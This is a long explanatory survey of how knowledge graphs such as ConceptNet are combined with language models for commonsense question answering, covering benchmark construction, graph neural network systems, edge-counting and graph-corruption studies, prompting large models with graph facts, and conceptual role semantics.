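In *CommonsenseQA*, Talmor, Herzig and colleagues (2018) wanted questions that people find easy but that nobody can answer by word association alone. They began by filtering ConceptNet, dropping general relations like RelatedTo, much-studied ones like IsA, non-English terms and terms longer than four words. This left 236,208 triples with 22 relations, so nearly all of the dictionary material was gone.

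They then looked for terms with at least three neighbours under the same relation. For example, AtLocation links "river" to "waterfall", "bridge" and "valley". A paid worker saw these four terms and wrote three questions about rivers, each with a different neighbour as its only correct answer. The question for "waterfall" asks where on a river you could catch water in an upright cup on a sunny day. The question for "bridge" asks where you could stand to see the water fall without getting wet.

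The worker added two more wrong answers to each question, picking one from ConceptNet, again with the same relation to "river" (here "pebble"), and making up the other ("mountain"). Other workers then tried the questions, and Talmor and colleagues discarded the 15% that failed this check. The final set had 12,247 questions with five candidate answers each.

Random guessing gets 20% right. On a sample of 100 questions, the majority answer of five people was right 88.9% of the time. Google's BERT-large, the best language model tested, scored 55.9%. When the wrong answers were replaced with random ConceptNet terms, BERT-large scored 92.3%, so the difficulty comes from wrong answers that are closely related to the question. The model did worst, at 23.8%, when the right answer had to meet several conditions and a wrong one met only one of them.

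This construction favours systems that use ConceptNet, because the right answer is always a ConceptNet term with an edge to the question's main term. *KagNet* (Lin, Chen and colleagues, 2019) found that over 98% of the pairs of question and candidate answer contained more than one ConceptNet term, which few other tasks would match. The edge alone does little to identify the right answer, because three of the four wrong answers have the same one. A program that discarded the made-up answer and guessed among the other four would score only 25%.

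Word vectors offer a rough check on how much the benchmark's tilt toward ConceptNet matters. Talmor and colleagues tested a program that chose the candidate whose vector was closest to the question's. It scored 29.1% with Numberbatch, which contains ConceptNet, and 22.3% with GloVe, which does not. But GloVe did better when they trained small networks on the questions with the same vectors. The organisers later stopped showing ConceptNet-based systems on the public leaderboard, presumably because of the overlap.

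The questions also cover common sense unevenly. AtLocation edges led to 47% of them, although only about one triple in 900 in Shen and Kejriwal's sample has that label. The subject matter is less skewed than the relation labels, because the workers never saw the relation. For example, one AtLocation edge led to a question about what audiences clap for.

Researchers usually report results on OpenBookQA alongside those on CommonsenseQA. OpenBookQA has 5,957 four-way multiple-choice questions about elementary science and comes with a collection of science facts. One question asks which of four objects would let the most heat through, and the answer is a steel spoon. Unlike CommonsenseQA, OpenBookQA was not built from ConceptNet, so it gives a better idea of how much the graph helps on questions that weren't drawn from it.

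### One question, step by step

*Scalable Multi-Hop Relational Reasoning for Knowledge-Aware Question Answering* (Feng, Chen et al., 2020) uses a CommonsenseQA question that asks where a child is likely to sit at a desk. The correct answer is "schoolroom", and the other candidates include "library" and "office building". Most systems of this kind answer it in four steps.

**Finding the concepts.** The program matches the words of the question and of one candidate to ConceptNet terms, after reducing the words to their base forms and dropping ones like "the". For the first candidate it finds "child", "sit", "desk" and "schoolroom". The matching is crude. In a question about what sort of pain you get from sitting too close to the television, it picks out "sort", which is irrelevant, and "close", which could also mean to shut something.

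**Retrieving a subgraph.** The program collects every term that lies on a path of one or two edges between the terms it found. For "schoolroom" it picks up "classroom", through (child, AtLocation, classroom) and (classroom, Synonym, schoolroom). It does the same for the other four candidates, producing five subgraphs per question. Longer paths bring in too many terms. With three edges, the average subgraph has more than 400 nodes, many of them irrelevant.

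The builders first merge relations to make the graph denser. Lin and colleagues reduced them to 17, and Feng and colleagues also added a reverse copy of each so that information could flow both ways. Synonym, SimilarTo and RelatedTo become a single relation, as do HasPrerequisite and HasSubevent. The label then shows only that a schoolroom and a classroom are related, not that they are the same thing. Merging therefore loses some of the labels that word vectors also discard.

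**Passing messages.** Each node starts with a vector, which in several of these systems comes from a language model that has processed ConceptNet's triples as text. A graph neural network then updates the vectors in rounds. In a typical version, the new vector of node $t$ is

$$h_t'=f\Big(\sum_{s}\alpha_{st}\,m_{st}\Big)+h_t$$

The sum runs over the neighbours $s$ of $t$, and over $t$ itself. The message $m_{st}$ depends on the neighbour's vector and on the relation between the two nodes. The attention weight $\alpha_{st}$ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much this message counts, and $f$ is a small neural network. After one round, the vector for "classroom" contains information from "child", and after two rounds the vector for "schoolroom" does too.

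**Scoring.** The language model processes the question and the candidate as ordinary text and produces a score. The graph network condenses its subgraph into a second score. In the simplest version, which Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *GNN Is a Counter?*, use, the program adds the two:

$$\text{score}(a)=\text{score}_{\text{text}}(a)+\text{score}_{\text{graph}}(a)$$

Other systems put the vectors from both sides through one more small network. Either way, the candidate with the highest score wins. With made-up numbers for three of the five candidates:

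| Candidate | Text | Graph | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| schoolroom | 1.0 | 0.8 | 1.8 |
| library | 1.2 | 0.3 | 1.5 |
| office building | 0.9 | 0.2 | 1.1 |

From the text alone, the program would have answered "library". Training on thousands of questions with known answers adjusts the language model and the graph network together so that right answers score highest. The examples don't mark which paths are good evidence, so if "desk" also has a short path to "library", the network has to learn how much each kind of path should count.

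### Paths, messages and exchange

The four best-known systems follow these steps and differ in how they process the subgraph and how closely they tie it to the text.

KagNet, built by Lin and colleagues, works with whole paths. It lists the paths of up to three edges from each question concept to each answer concept and discards about a third of them as implausible. A small network then processes the edges and relation labels of each remaining path in order. Attention weights determine how much each path counts, and then how much each pair of concepts counts. You can look up which paths had the highest weights, but the number of paths grows exponentially with their length, so the method requires a lot of computation on larger subgraphs.

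Feng and colleagues' system, MHGRN, avoids listing the paths. An ordinary graph network passes a message one edge per layer, whereas MHGRN sends it along a path of several edges in a single layer. The weight of a path depends on its sequence of relations. For a path with three relations, and leaving out a part that depends on whether the end nodes come from the question or the answer, it is

$$\alpha\propto e^{\delta(r_1)+\delta(r_2)+\delta(r_3)}\cdot e^{\tau(r_1,r_2)+\tau(r_2,r_3)}$$

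Here $\delta$ scores each relation in light of the question and candidate, and $\tau$ scores each pair of successive relations. Feng and colleagues argue that without $\tau$, the network might give a high weight to a sequence that makes little sense, such as AtLocation followed by CapableOf, or to two RelatedTo edges in a row. Because the weight splits into these parts, the program can add up all the paths without going through each one. Accuracy was highest with paths of up to three edges and fell with longer ones, probably because errors build up along a chain.

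In both systems, the text influences the weights in the graph, but the graph doesn't change how the system represents the question. *QA-GNN* (Yasunaga, Ren and colleagues, 2021) adds a node for the question and its candidate answer, and links it to the concepts they mention. This node exchanges messages with the concept nodes, so the representations of both the question and the concepts change each round. QA-GNN also uses the language model to rate how relevant each concept is to the question, and keeps only the top 200. Removing the links to the question node lowered accuracy on development questions from 76.5% to 74.8%, and leaving out the relevance ratings lowered it to 75.6%.

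QA-GNN's question node seems to have helped with negation. Lin and colleagues had identified negation as a weakness of KagNet, because its matching step does not take "not" into account. On questions with words like "not" or "unlikely", the language model alone scored 54.2%, MHGRN 54.8% and QA-GNN 58.8%. When asked what a round brush is an example of if it is not used for hair, the language model chose "hair brush" and QA-GNN chose "art supply". But QA-GNN answered incorrectly when Yasunaga and colleagues put two negations into a question about a dull book.

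QA-GNN encodes the whole question as one vector before the graph has any influence. *GreaseLM* (Zhang, Bosselut and colleagues, 2022) instead lets the language model and the graph network interact over several layers. It adds a special token to the text and a special node to the graph. In each of the upper layers, the language model updates the text, the graph network updates the subgraph, and a small network mixes the vectors of the special token and the special node. In the next layer, every word can receive information from the token, and the graph's concepts can receive it from the node, so the graph can affect how the model represents individual words.

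Zhang and colleagues illustrate this with a question that mentions bugs and a windshield and contains the word "unlikely". QA-GNN answered "motor vehicle", while GreaseLM correctly answered "airplane". GreaseLM's attention to "bug" rose in the middle layers and then fell, which they thought fitted the word "unlikely". This is one chosen example, and a plausible pattern of attention weights is weak evidence of how a network reached its answer. Their comparison by question type is somewhat better evidence. The two systems did about equally well on questions without prepositional phrases, and GreaseLM did better on more complicated ones.

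### What the graph added

The official CommonsenseQA test answers are secret, and researchers can submit predictions only every two weeks. Lin and colleagues therefore set aside 1,241 of the public training questions as their own test, and later projects used the same questions. In the table below, every system tested on CommonsenseQA uses the same language model, RoBERTa-large, which has about 355 million parameters. The systems tested on OpenBookQA use AristoRoBERTa, a version that also receives science facts as text.

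| System | Use of the subgraph | CommonsenseQA | OpenBookQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model alone | none | 68.7% | 78.4% |
| KagNet | encodes paths one at a time | 69.0% | not reported |
| MHGRN | sends messages along whole paths | 71.1% | 80.6% |
| QA-GNN | adds the question as a node | 73.4% | 82.8% |
| GreaseLM | exchanges information in several layers | 74.2% | 84.8% |

KagNet beats the language model alone by four questions, which is too few to mean anything. GreaseLM beats QA-GNN on CommonsenseQA by about ten questions, but repeated runs of either system typically differ by several. GreaseLM beats the language model alone by 68 questions, which is far too many to be luck. The gain on OpenBookQA is about as big, so the overlap between CommonsenseQA and ConceptNet can't be the whole explanation.

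Adding a graph does not always help. Yasunaga and colleagues also tried two simpler ways of encoding the subgraph. Both scored slightly below the plain language model on CommonsenseQA, and on OpenBookQA they scored 74.6% and 71.8%, well below the plain model's 78.4%. A noisy subgraph can evidently lower accuracy if the network handles it badly.

It is also unclear how the graph helped the better systems. Wang and colleagues matched them with a program that does little more than count edges. UnifiedQA, a larger language model with 11 billion adjustable numbers, used no graph and scored 87.2% on OpenBookQA, above every system in the table. On the official CommonsenseQA test it scored 79.1%, compared with 76.1% for QA-GNN and 72.1% for RoBERTa alone. The graph seems to have made up for some of what a small model had not learned from text, and models in use today are far larger than UnifiedQA.

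### Triples as text

The easiest way to give a language model a graph is to write the triples out as sentences and put them next to the question. This needs no graph network and works with any language model. Lin and colleagues tried it in 2019 with an older kind of network that had not learned from large amounts of text. The network scored 31.0% with the sentences and 32.1% without them.

Writing the graph as text works better with a stronger model. In *VisKG-LM*, Peng, Jin and colleagues (2026) wrote each subgraph as a list of paths, including the relation labels, and gave the list to RoBERTa-large. The model scored 71.0%, about the same as MHGRN and 2.3 points above its score without a graph. The researchers note two drawbacks, that flat text doesn't directly show where paths branch or share a beginning, and that the model has to process the whole list again for every question.

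### Graph facts as training questions

Another approach uses the graph only during training. In 2022, Kim and colleagues converted commonsense graphs into questions, trained a language model on them, and tested whether it could answer other commonsense questions without further training. Like COMET, this model learns the graph's contents, but it does so by answering questions rather than completing triples.

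*What Survives a Loop?* (Peng and Decker, November 2026) uses a similar method to prepare a model for CommonsenseQA. A program turns the triple (bird, CapableOf, fly) into a question about what a bird can do. "Fly" is the right answer, and the program draws four wrong ones from the end terms of other CapableOf triples, leaving out any that the graph lists as true of birds. Some of these "wrong" answers are surely right, because the graph has gaps. The model trains on about 26,000 such questions, then on CommonsenseQA itself. At test time it sees only the question and the candidate answers.

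All 14 models tested did better with the warm-up, and ten gained between 2 and about 4 points. RoBERTa-base, a smaller relative of the model in the table above, went from 60.7% to 63.3%. The smallest gain was 0.17 points, for one of the paper's own models, and the largest was 17.97 points, for GPT-2, which went from 31.8% to 49.8%.

These gains don't all come from the facts in the graph. The warm-up questions have the same five-way format as the test, so the models also practiced choosing among five answers, and they got more training overall. GPT-2 gained 11.5 points when Peng and Decker gave it dictionary definitions and example sentences instead, with no multiple-choice practice, which suggests that much of its improvement came from extra training of almost any relevant kind. The warm-up triples also concern terms and answer options from CommonsenseQA's training questions, so the gain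 might be smaller on a less closely related test.

### Subgraphs as pictures

Peng and colleagues' own system, VisKG-LM, came out in September 2026 and turns each subgraph into an image of a page. It prints the same relation-labelled paths on a square canvas, merging shared beginnings to show the branches. Once per candidate, an image encoder built for reading documents converts the page into 832 vectors, which the program stores and never changes. RoBERTa-large processes the question and candidate as text, and only its top layer uses the stored vectors.

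| System (CommonsenseQA) | Development questions | Test questions |
|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa-large, no graph | 73.1% | 68.7% |
| The same paths as text | 77.6% | 71.0% |
| VisKG-LM | 78.1% | 75.2% |

The middle row is the control, since it contains the same information in a different form. VisKG-LM beat it by 4.2 points on the test questions but by only half a point on the development questions, which researchers use to choose their settings, so the size of the advantage depends a good deal on the question set. On OpenBookQA's test questions, VisKG-LM led by 6.5 points, 85.6% against 79.1%. GreaseLM scored 74.0% on CommonsenseQA in Peng and colleagues' comparison, slightly below the figure in the original paper.

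The comparison does not show that a picture is a better format than text, because VisKG-LM also has about 47 million more adjustable parameters than the control and a separate mechanism for weighing the graph's contribution. The gain also disappeared when a general-purpose image encoder replaced the one for documents: VisKG-LM then scored 71.0% on the CommonsenseQA test questions, the same as the control. The document encoder is good at recognising printed words, so part of the gain may come from its earlier training.

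Storing the vectors was meant to save time, since GreaseLM has to process a subgraph again whenever it scores a candidate. Preparing the pictures for CommonsenseQA took about three hours and 21 gigabytes of storage. Peng and colleagues measured speed on a set of medical questions, where VisKG-LM needed 25% less computing time than GreaseLM. But VisKG-LM was slower overall because of the time it took to load the stored vectors, averaging 24.9 milliseconds per batch of questions compared with GreaseLM's 16.0.

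## Whether models use what the graph says

GreaseLM answered 68 more CommonsenseQA questions correctly than its language model did alone, so adding ConceptNet can raise accuracy. People who build such systems usually also claim that the system reasons over the graph, for example by following links from "child" to "classroom" to "schoolroom" and concluding that a child sits at a desk in a schoolroom. Higher accuracy alone doesn't show this. The number of links between a question and a candidate answer might be a good clue whatever the links mean, or the extra network might simply make training go better. Researchers have tested the claim by removing parts of the systems and by giving them false graphs.

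### Counting edges

Wang and colleagues pruned three of the systems, KagNet, MHGRN and QA-GNN. Their method penalises a network during training for the parameters it keeps, then deletes those that contribute little. All three systems were at least as accurate afterwards, so they had not needed the deleted parameters.

In each system, pruning removed nearly all of the layer that handles the starting node vectors, which are the main way the graph network distinguishes "child" from "desk". In QA-GNN it also removed the layer for the relevance ratings, although Yasunaga and colleagues had found that the model scored about a point lower without those ratings. The layer that survived best handles each edge's relation label and the types of the two nodes it joins. A node's type records only whether it is a concept from the question, a concept from the candidate answer, another concept, or the special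 node for the question as a whole.

Wang and colleagues then built a much simpler replacement, the Graph Soft Counter. A tiny network gives each edge a weight $w_{st}$ between 0 and 1, using only the relation label and the two node types. The rest is addition, in two rounds:

$$h_t^{(1)}=\sum_s w_{st},\qquad h_t^{(2)}=\sum_s\left(w_{st}+h_s^{(1)}\right)$$

Each sum runs over the nodes $s$ that have an edge to $t$. The graph's score for a candidate is the question node's number from the second round, and the program adds this score to the language model's score.

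As an example with made-up weights, suppose an AtLocation edge from a question concept to an answer concept has a weight of 0.8, and edges into the question node have a weight of 0.1 from each question concept and 0.3 from the answer concept. (The example ignores the reverse copies of the edges.) If "child" and "desk" both have an AtLocation edge to "schoolroom", the "schoolroom" node has 1.6 after the first round. After the second, the question node has 0.1 + 0.1 + (0.3 + 1.6) = 2.1, which is the score for "schoolroom". If only "desk" has such an edge to "library", the score for "library" is 1.3.

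The table compares the counter with two of the systems it replaces, using the same language models as before.

| System | Adjustable numbers in the graph part | CommonsenseQA | OpenBookQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model alone | none | 68.7% | 78.4% |
| MHGRN | 547,000 | 71.1% | 80.6% |
| QA-GNN | 2.8 million | 73.4% | 82.8% |
| Graph Soft Counter | 3,000 | 74.5% | 86.7% |

Wang and colleagues also tried an even cruder version that counted the edges of each type in a subgraph and passed the counts to a small network. It scored 73.6% on CommonsenseQA when counting single edges and 74.1% when counting pairs of successive edges, about the same as QA-GNN.

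The counter did best when its subgraph contained only the concepts in the question and the candidate answer. It scored 74.5% with this subgraph and 73.9% with up to 256 nodes. The difference is too small to matter, but intermediate concepts such as "classroom" added nothing. This weakens the case that these systems get their gains by following chains of edges.

If you replaced "desk" and "schoolroom" with codes once the subgraph was in place, the counter would give exactly the same score. It is a nearly pure example of a program that uses the relations between terms and no information about the terms themselves. The content of ConceptNet still matters, though. Before counting, the program looked up both words and found an edge between them, which is there because of what people know about desks. The common sense comes in through that lookup, and everything after it is a weighted tally.

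Counting probably suits CommonsenseQA especially well. The edge to the question's main term can't single out the right answer, but the worker added words to make only one answer fit, and some of those words are likely to have edges to that answer too.

A small program can match a large one without the two working the same way, so Wang and colleagues compared the systems' answers. The counter's answers overlapped more with those of QA-GNN and MHGRN than with those of the language model alone. The overlaps are only a rough guide, because two training runs of the counter were both right on just 69% of the questions. Together, the overlaps and the pruning results make it likely that the larger networks were mostly doing something close to counting.

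### Corrupting every edge

A more direct test is to change what the graph says and see whether the answers get worse. Raman, Chan and colleagues (2020) did this in *Learning to Deceive Knowledge Graph Augmented Models via Targeted Perturbation*, using MHGRN and a simpler system that also weighs paths. Two of the researchers, Peifeng Wang and Xiang Ren, had helped to build MHGRN. The team trained each system on the original ConceptNet, froze it, and then gave it the test questions with every edge in the graph corrupted.

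The researchers corrupted the graph in four simple ways and in a fifth way that an algorithm learned. The table shows the results for MHGRN, which are lower than the earlier figures because MHGRN used a smaller language model here, BERT-base. The last two rows are for comparison.

| Graph at test time | CommonsenseQA | OpenBookQA |
|---|---|---|
| True ConceptNet | 57.2% | 68.0% |
| Labels swapped between random pairs of edges | 53.4% | 67.3% |
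| Each label replaced with an implausible one | 52.2% | 67.6% |
| Each end term replaced with an unconnected term | 52.2% | 67.0% |
| All but ten edges deleted | 51.0% | 67.6% |
| Labels replaced by the learned method | 55.5% | 67.7% |
| Graph network's output replaced with zeros | 54.0% | 66.4% |
| No graph in training or testing | 53.4% | 62.0% |

The graph's contents made almost no difference on OpenBookQA. MHGRN lost less than half a point when nearly every edge was removed. With zeros in place of the graph network's output, it kept 4.4 of the 6 points it had gained over the language model alone. Most of that gain therefore can't come from facts the system looked up for the test questions. Training alongside a graph network may have improved the language model itself, but Raman and colleagues leave the cause open. Chance may also account for part of the gain, since Wang and colleagues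 found that repeated runs of a plain language model on OpenBookQA typically varied by about two points.

On CommonsenseQA, by contrast, each simple corruption reduced MHGRN's performance to that of the language model alone, or lower. So the system did depend on the relation labels and on which terms had edges between them.

The learned corruption complicates this. An algorithm replaced relation labels one at a time, choosing among those that made an edge least plausible, and was rewarded when MHGRN's answers stayed close to the right ones. For example, it changed (print, Antonym, handwritten) to (print, NotDesires, handwritten), which makes no sense. After the algorithm had changed every edge, MHGRN kept a little over half of its gain.

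Raman and colleagues measured how far each graph had drifted from the original by using a separate program to rate the plausibility of its edges from 0 to 1. The true graph's edges averaged 0.94. Swapping labels at random lowered the average only to 0.83 but eliminated MHGRN's entire gain from the graph, while the learned corruption lowered it to 0.31 and left about half the gain. MHGRN's use of a label is evidently only loosely related to whether the edge makes sense to a person.

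The labels may still affect MHGRN's answers. The learning algorithm had feedback on accuracy, so it could search for wrong labels that happened to have the same effect on MHGRN as the right ones. A frozen network represents each label as a fixed set of numbers. If the numbers for NotDesires are close to those for Antonym in some setting, one label can replace the other, whatever the words mean in English.

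A weighted tally would respond similarly. Random labels would spoil its totals, new end terms would remove the links between question and answer, and a wrong label with the right weight would leave the score unchanged. Together, the two studies suggest that on CommonsenseQA these systems use ConceptNet as evidence of how strongly, and by what kinds of edge, a candidate is connected to the question. On OpenBookQA, the two systems that Raman and colleagues tested show little sign of using the graph even in this way. Their study did not include QA-GNN or GreaseLM, which came later and combine the text and the graph more closely.

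A similar split appeared in two programs that recommend films using a graph of facts about them. Swapping every label left their scores unchanged at 96.6 and 97.5, on a scale where guessing gets 50. Deleting nearly all the edges lowered both scores to about 90, slightly worse than with no graph.

### The paths as explanations

The KagNet and MHGRN papers offered the highest-weighted paths as a way to see why a system chose its answer. Raman and colleagues sampled 30 questions that MHGRN had answered correctly and retrieved the top path for each candidate answer. Three people then judged whether each path made sense and whether it was relevant to the question and that candidate.

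On a scale from 0 to 1, paths from the true graph averaged about 0.36 for making sense on both benchmarks. For relevance, they averaged 0.08 on CommonsenseQA and 0.11 on OpenBookQA. The learned corruption hardly changed the ratings on CommonsenseQA, where paths from the corrupted graph scored 0.35 for making sense and 0.12 for relevance. On OpenBookQA, the score for making sense fell to 0.20.

The low relevance scores partly reflect the study's design, because most candidates are wrong and a path to a wrong answer has little to explain. The raters also agreed only slightly. But a path can make sense even when its candidate is wrong, and only about a third of the paths from the true graph did. A reader who took the highest-weighted path as the system's reason would often be trusting a path that people would not accept as a reason.

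### ConceptNet in the prompt

The systems above use language models with at most a few hundred million parameters. For a much larger model available only through a company's servers, the practical way to supply a graph is to put edges in the prompt with the question. Zhang (2025) tried this with ConceptNet and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 in *Enhancing Large Language Models with Reliable Knowledge Graphs*.

| Model and prompt | CommonsenseQA | OpenBookQA |
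|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, question only | 71.0% | 60.0% |
| GPT-3.5 with nearby edges, as triples | 70.1% | 83.2% |
| GPT-3.5 with the same edges, as sentences | 73.9% | 86.5% |
| GPT-3.5 with Zhang's full method | 81.8% | 92.4% |
| GPT-4, question only | 78.6% | 91.0% |

The nearby edges are those within two steps of the question's concepts. They lowered GPT-3.5's score on CommonsenseQA by about one point or raised it by about three, depending on how Zhang wrote them out.

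Zhang's full method, KnowGPT, did much better. It learns by trial and error to find short, relevant paths through ConceptNet. A second component then learns which edges to use for a given question, and how to write them, based on whether GPT-3.5 answers correctly. With this help, GPT-3.5 outperformed GPT-4.

Some of that 10.8-point gain on CommonsenseQA may come from learning patterns specific to the benchmark, since its right answers are all neighbours of the question's main term in ConceptNet. GPT-3.5 without the graph had no chance to learn those patterns. The OpenBookQA gain also looks too large, because the 60.0% for GPT-3.5 probably understates what it could do with a better prompt. Llama 3, a far smaller model with 8 billion parameters, scored 73.0% without a graph in Zhang's comparison. Three competing methods of prompting a model with a graph scored between 73.4% and 78.4% on CommonsenseQA,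 and none scored above GPT-4 without a graph. Zhang gave the graph only to GPT-3.5, so it is unclear whether GPT-4 would have gained anything from it.

### When retrieval helps

*A Pilot Empirical Study on When and How to Use Knowledge Graphs* (Yuan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compared six methods of retrieving graph facts for a language model. On 700 CommonsenseQA questions, Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters scored 39.1% alone and 42.1% to 51.5% with the six methods.

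A language model had written the graph, which was not ConceptNet, from the test questions, with the correct answers in its prompt. The graph therefore probably contained the facts that pointed to the right answers, but the small Llama 2 model still got about half the questions wrong. Either the methods failed to find the right facts or the model failed to apply them.

Replacing the model raised the score far more than adding the graph did. Llama 3, about the same size and one generation newer, scored 73.8% with no help. Two commercial models from 2024, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro and OpenAI's GPT-4o, scored 83.8% and 84.6%, close to the human score of 88.9%. Yuan and colleagues suggest that the commercial models may already have learned enough common sense in training.

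Retrieval was more useful for specialised knowledge. On questions from Chinese medical licensing exams, one method raised the score of the 7-billion-parameter Qwen 1.5 from 64.1% to 75.4%. It raised the score of the newer, 72-billion-parameter Qwen 2 only from 84.6% to 86.7%. These gains somewhat overstate the method's benefit, because a language model had again written the graph from the exam material.

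Yuan and colleagues' pharmacist exam is a fairer test because they ran it with two graphs. With a general medical graph that covered only part of what the exam required, five of the six methods lowered Qwen 1.5's accuracy. With a graph built from the exam material, all six raised it. Retrieved facts help when the model lacks them and the graph contains them. Current models lack the facts needed for commonsense questions much less often than RoBERTa did.

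### Knowledge written on demand

A model that already has most of this knowledge can write out what it needs for each question. Jayaweera, Yanqui and Dorr (2025), in *Commonsense on Demand*, tested this on judging whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. For example, if the first sentence describes a woman with a very big grin and the second says she has been shot, it helps to know that people who have been shot don't usually grin.

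The experiment tested two models, Meta's Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, on 2,000 sentence pairs from each of two collections. In SNLI, the first sentence is a short description of an everyday scene. In ANLI, it is a longer passage, and people wrote the second sentence to make models answer wrongly. Each model first wrote one commonsense statement for a pair, then judged the pair with that statement in its prompt. In a third condition, another model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, rated how helpful each statement was, and the program used only statements with a high rating.

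| Model and collection | No statement | Always a statement | Only highly rated statements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, SNLI | 69.5% | 65.9% | 73.4% |
| Llama 3.1, ANLI | 63.3% | 63.8% | 67.1% |
| gpt-oss-120b, SNLI | 76.8% | 79.2% | 85.3% |
| gpt-oss-120b, ANLI | 68.6% | 66.8% | 73.5% |

Always adding a statement helped in two cases and hurt in two. The results in the last column are better throughout, but that procedure can't be used in practice because the rating model was given the correct answer. They suggest how much a good way of choosing statements might help.

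The statements tended to make the models infer too much. On SNLI, gpt-oss-120b got better at spotting contradictions (from 47.5% to 69.0%) but worse at recognising when the first sentence neither implied nor contradicted the second (from 95.8% to 73.9%). In one example, the first sentence says that a woman is helping a girl with an experiment, and the second says that a mother is helping her child. The generated statement was that a mother is typically a woman who helps her child. That is true, but it doesn't follow that a woman who helps a child is the child's mother, and the model wrongly accepted the second sentence. Commonsense edges can easily lead to the same mistake, which the word "typically" did not prevent in this example.

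Jayaweera and colleagues did not compare generated statements with edges from a graph, so the choice between them has to rest on general reasoning. A generated statement can fit the question exactly, whereas ConceptNet is unlikely to have an edge that connects being shot with grinning. A program that retrieved everything near "woman" and "grin" would collect a lot of irrelevant material.

A statement that a model generates, like a graph it generates, can't add knowledge the model lacks. When such a statement improves an answer, the model already contained the knowledge but had failed to apply it.

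A lexical graph can also contribute to training. *Conceptizer* (Zheng and Shani, 2026) changed language model training so that a model gets some credit for predicting any word that would mean the same in context, not only the word that comes next. The synonyms came from WordNet and two language models, and a further model filtered them. The change improved results on tests of knowledge and sentiment but gave no clear gain on commonsense tests. Because so much of the material came from language models, it is hard to tell what WordNet contributed.

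### Named people and places

Tests like CommonsenseQA ask about general concepts, such as children and desks. Toroghi, Moradi Kalarde and Sanner (2026), in *CommonWhy*, describe large models' performance on such tests as nearly ideal. They built a harder test that applies common sense to particular people, places and events. One of its 15,000 questions asks why An Chang-ok could not have voted for Choi Kyu-hah to become president of South Korea. Acceptable answers include that An was born in 2003, long after Choi took office in 1979, and that Choi did not become president through a public election.

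OpenAI's o3 got the best score without a graph, about 68%. GPT-5.1 scored 60.5% on questions about well-known subjects and 57.1% on obscure ones. Both models date from 2025, and newer ones would probably do better. GPT-4o graded the answers by matching them against a list, so a sensible reason missing from the list would count as wrong.

Every fact the questions require is in Wikidata, a public graph of facts about named things. This ought to favour systems that can consult the graph, so Toroghi and colleagues tried two with GPT-5.1. One has the model write an answer, then checks and corrects its claims against Wikidata. It scored 62.3% on well-known subjects and 56.2% on obscure ones, no clear improvement over GPT-5.1 alone. The other translates each question into a formal database query and scored about 20%. A query can return a person's birth year but not the rule that people must be born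 before they can vote.

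## The case that meaning lies in relations between concepts

Numberbatch, the graph networks and the edge counter all worked with the links between ConceptNet's terms, since ConceptNet contains little else. Whether a program could get the meaning of "lemon" from these links depends on what meaning is. According to conceptual role semantics, a word or thought gets its meaning from its role in a thinker's reasoning, including what leads the thinker to it and what the thinker concludes or does as a result. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Conceptual Role Semantics* traces the theory to Wittgenstein's remark that the meaning of a word is its use in the language, and credits the philosopher Wilfrid Sellars with the first systematic version built around inference.

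### Words that suit the theory

The easiest case is "and". In Gilbert Harman's *(Nonsolipsistic) Conceptual Role Semantics* (1987), a symbol means "and" if a thinker finds these steps immediate and obvious:

$$\frac{P\qquad Q}{P\text{ and }Q}\qquad\qquad\frac{P\text{ and }Q}{P}\qquad\qquad\frac{P\text{ and }Q}{Q}$$

The symbol could be any squiggle, and nobody has to point at anything in the world to explain it.

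Someone who moves freely between "he is a bachelor" and "he is an unmarried man" seems to have the concept "bachelor". "Checkmate" depends on a larger set of connections. A king is in checkmate if it is under attack and no legal move would end the attack, so you can't explain the word without "king", "attack" and "legal move", and those lead to the rest of the rules of chess. The pieces can be marble or plastic, and good players can play without any by calling out their moves. Ned Block (1997), in *Semantics, Conceptual Role*, gives the same account of "force", "mass" and "momentum". None of these terms can be defined without the others, and students learn them together by solving problems.

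Not every set of rules gives a word a meaning. The logician Arthur Prior invented the word "tonk", whose rules let you conclude "P tonk Q" from P, and Q from "P tonk Q". With these rules, you can get from "grass is green" to "grass is not green" in two steps. The usual reply is that a new word has a meaning only if its rules don't let you draw new conclusions in the old vocabulary.

In Harman's version of the theory, a concept's role extends well beyond logic to include its part in perception and action. The concept of red therefore depends partly on seeing red things, and the concept of danger depends partly on how thoughts about danger change what you do. But even colour concepts have inferential links. Green is a sign that some fruits are unripe, and something red at one place and time is not also green there.

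ConceptNet can represent the role of "bachelor" quite well, as (bachelor, IsA, unmarried man), but not the roles of "and" or "checkmate". The rules for "and" connect whole statements, whereas an edge connects two terms. A position is checkmate only if every possible move leaves the king in check, and Lenat had found in building Cyc that statements with "every" or "some" don't fit between two nodes.

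### Piantadosi and Hill on language models

Piantadosi and Hill (2022), in *Meaning without reference in large language models*, used the theory to answer critics who say a model trained only on text can't have meanings because nothing connects its words to things. Their argument has five steps.

1. Reference does not determine meaning in general. "Justice" has no referent you could point to, and you can think about an accordion the size of an aphid although there isn't one.
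2. Meaning comes largely from conceptual role. A postage stamp could be made of clear glass, be larger than a house, or consist of a scent that ants leave on their letters. What makes it a stamp is its connection with paying, letters and delivery.
3. Conceptual role consists of relations among a system's internal states.
4. Language models' internal states stand in some of the right relations.
5. Language models therefore probably have some of the meanings that people have, though not all.

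The examples in step 1 show that reference can't be all there is to meaning. Reference may still matter for "lemon", and Piantadosi and Hill allow for this. They treat it as one optional part of a word's role, which matters for some concepts and not for others. In their view, sight, hearing and the ability to act would enrich a model's concepts, just as the discovery that water is H₂O enriched a concept people already had.

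Step 3 makes some popular arguments on both sides irrelevant. If meaning depends on how internal states relate to each other, neither a model's training on word prediction nor its size can settle whether it has meaning.

Step 4 is a factual claim. Piantadosi and Hill expect text to contain evidence of conceptual roles because human conceptual roles produced it, just as one can work out a theory of gravity from the moon's movements because gravity produced them. Part of their evidence is that word vectors line up along scales such as small to big and safe to dangerous. This is rather weak, since vectors can line up this way without supporting any particular conclusion about an ant or an elephant. Models' success at answering questions, continuing stories and solving reasoning problems is better evidence, because those tasks require drawing the right conclusions. In *Do Language Models Have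 Semantics?*, Anders Søgaard (2025) finds it odd to deny that models have this kind of meaning, given their human-level results at judging whether one sentence follows from another. He argues that memorised answers can't explain these results, because the models are too small to store most of their training text.

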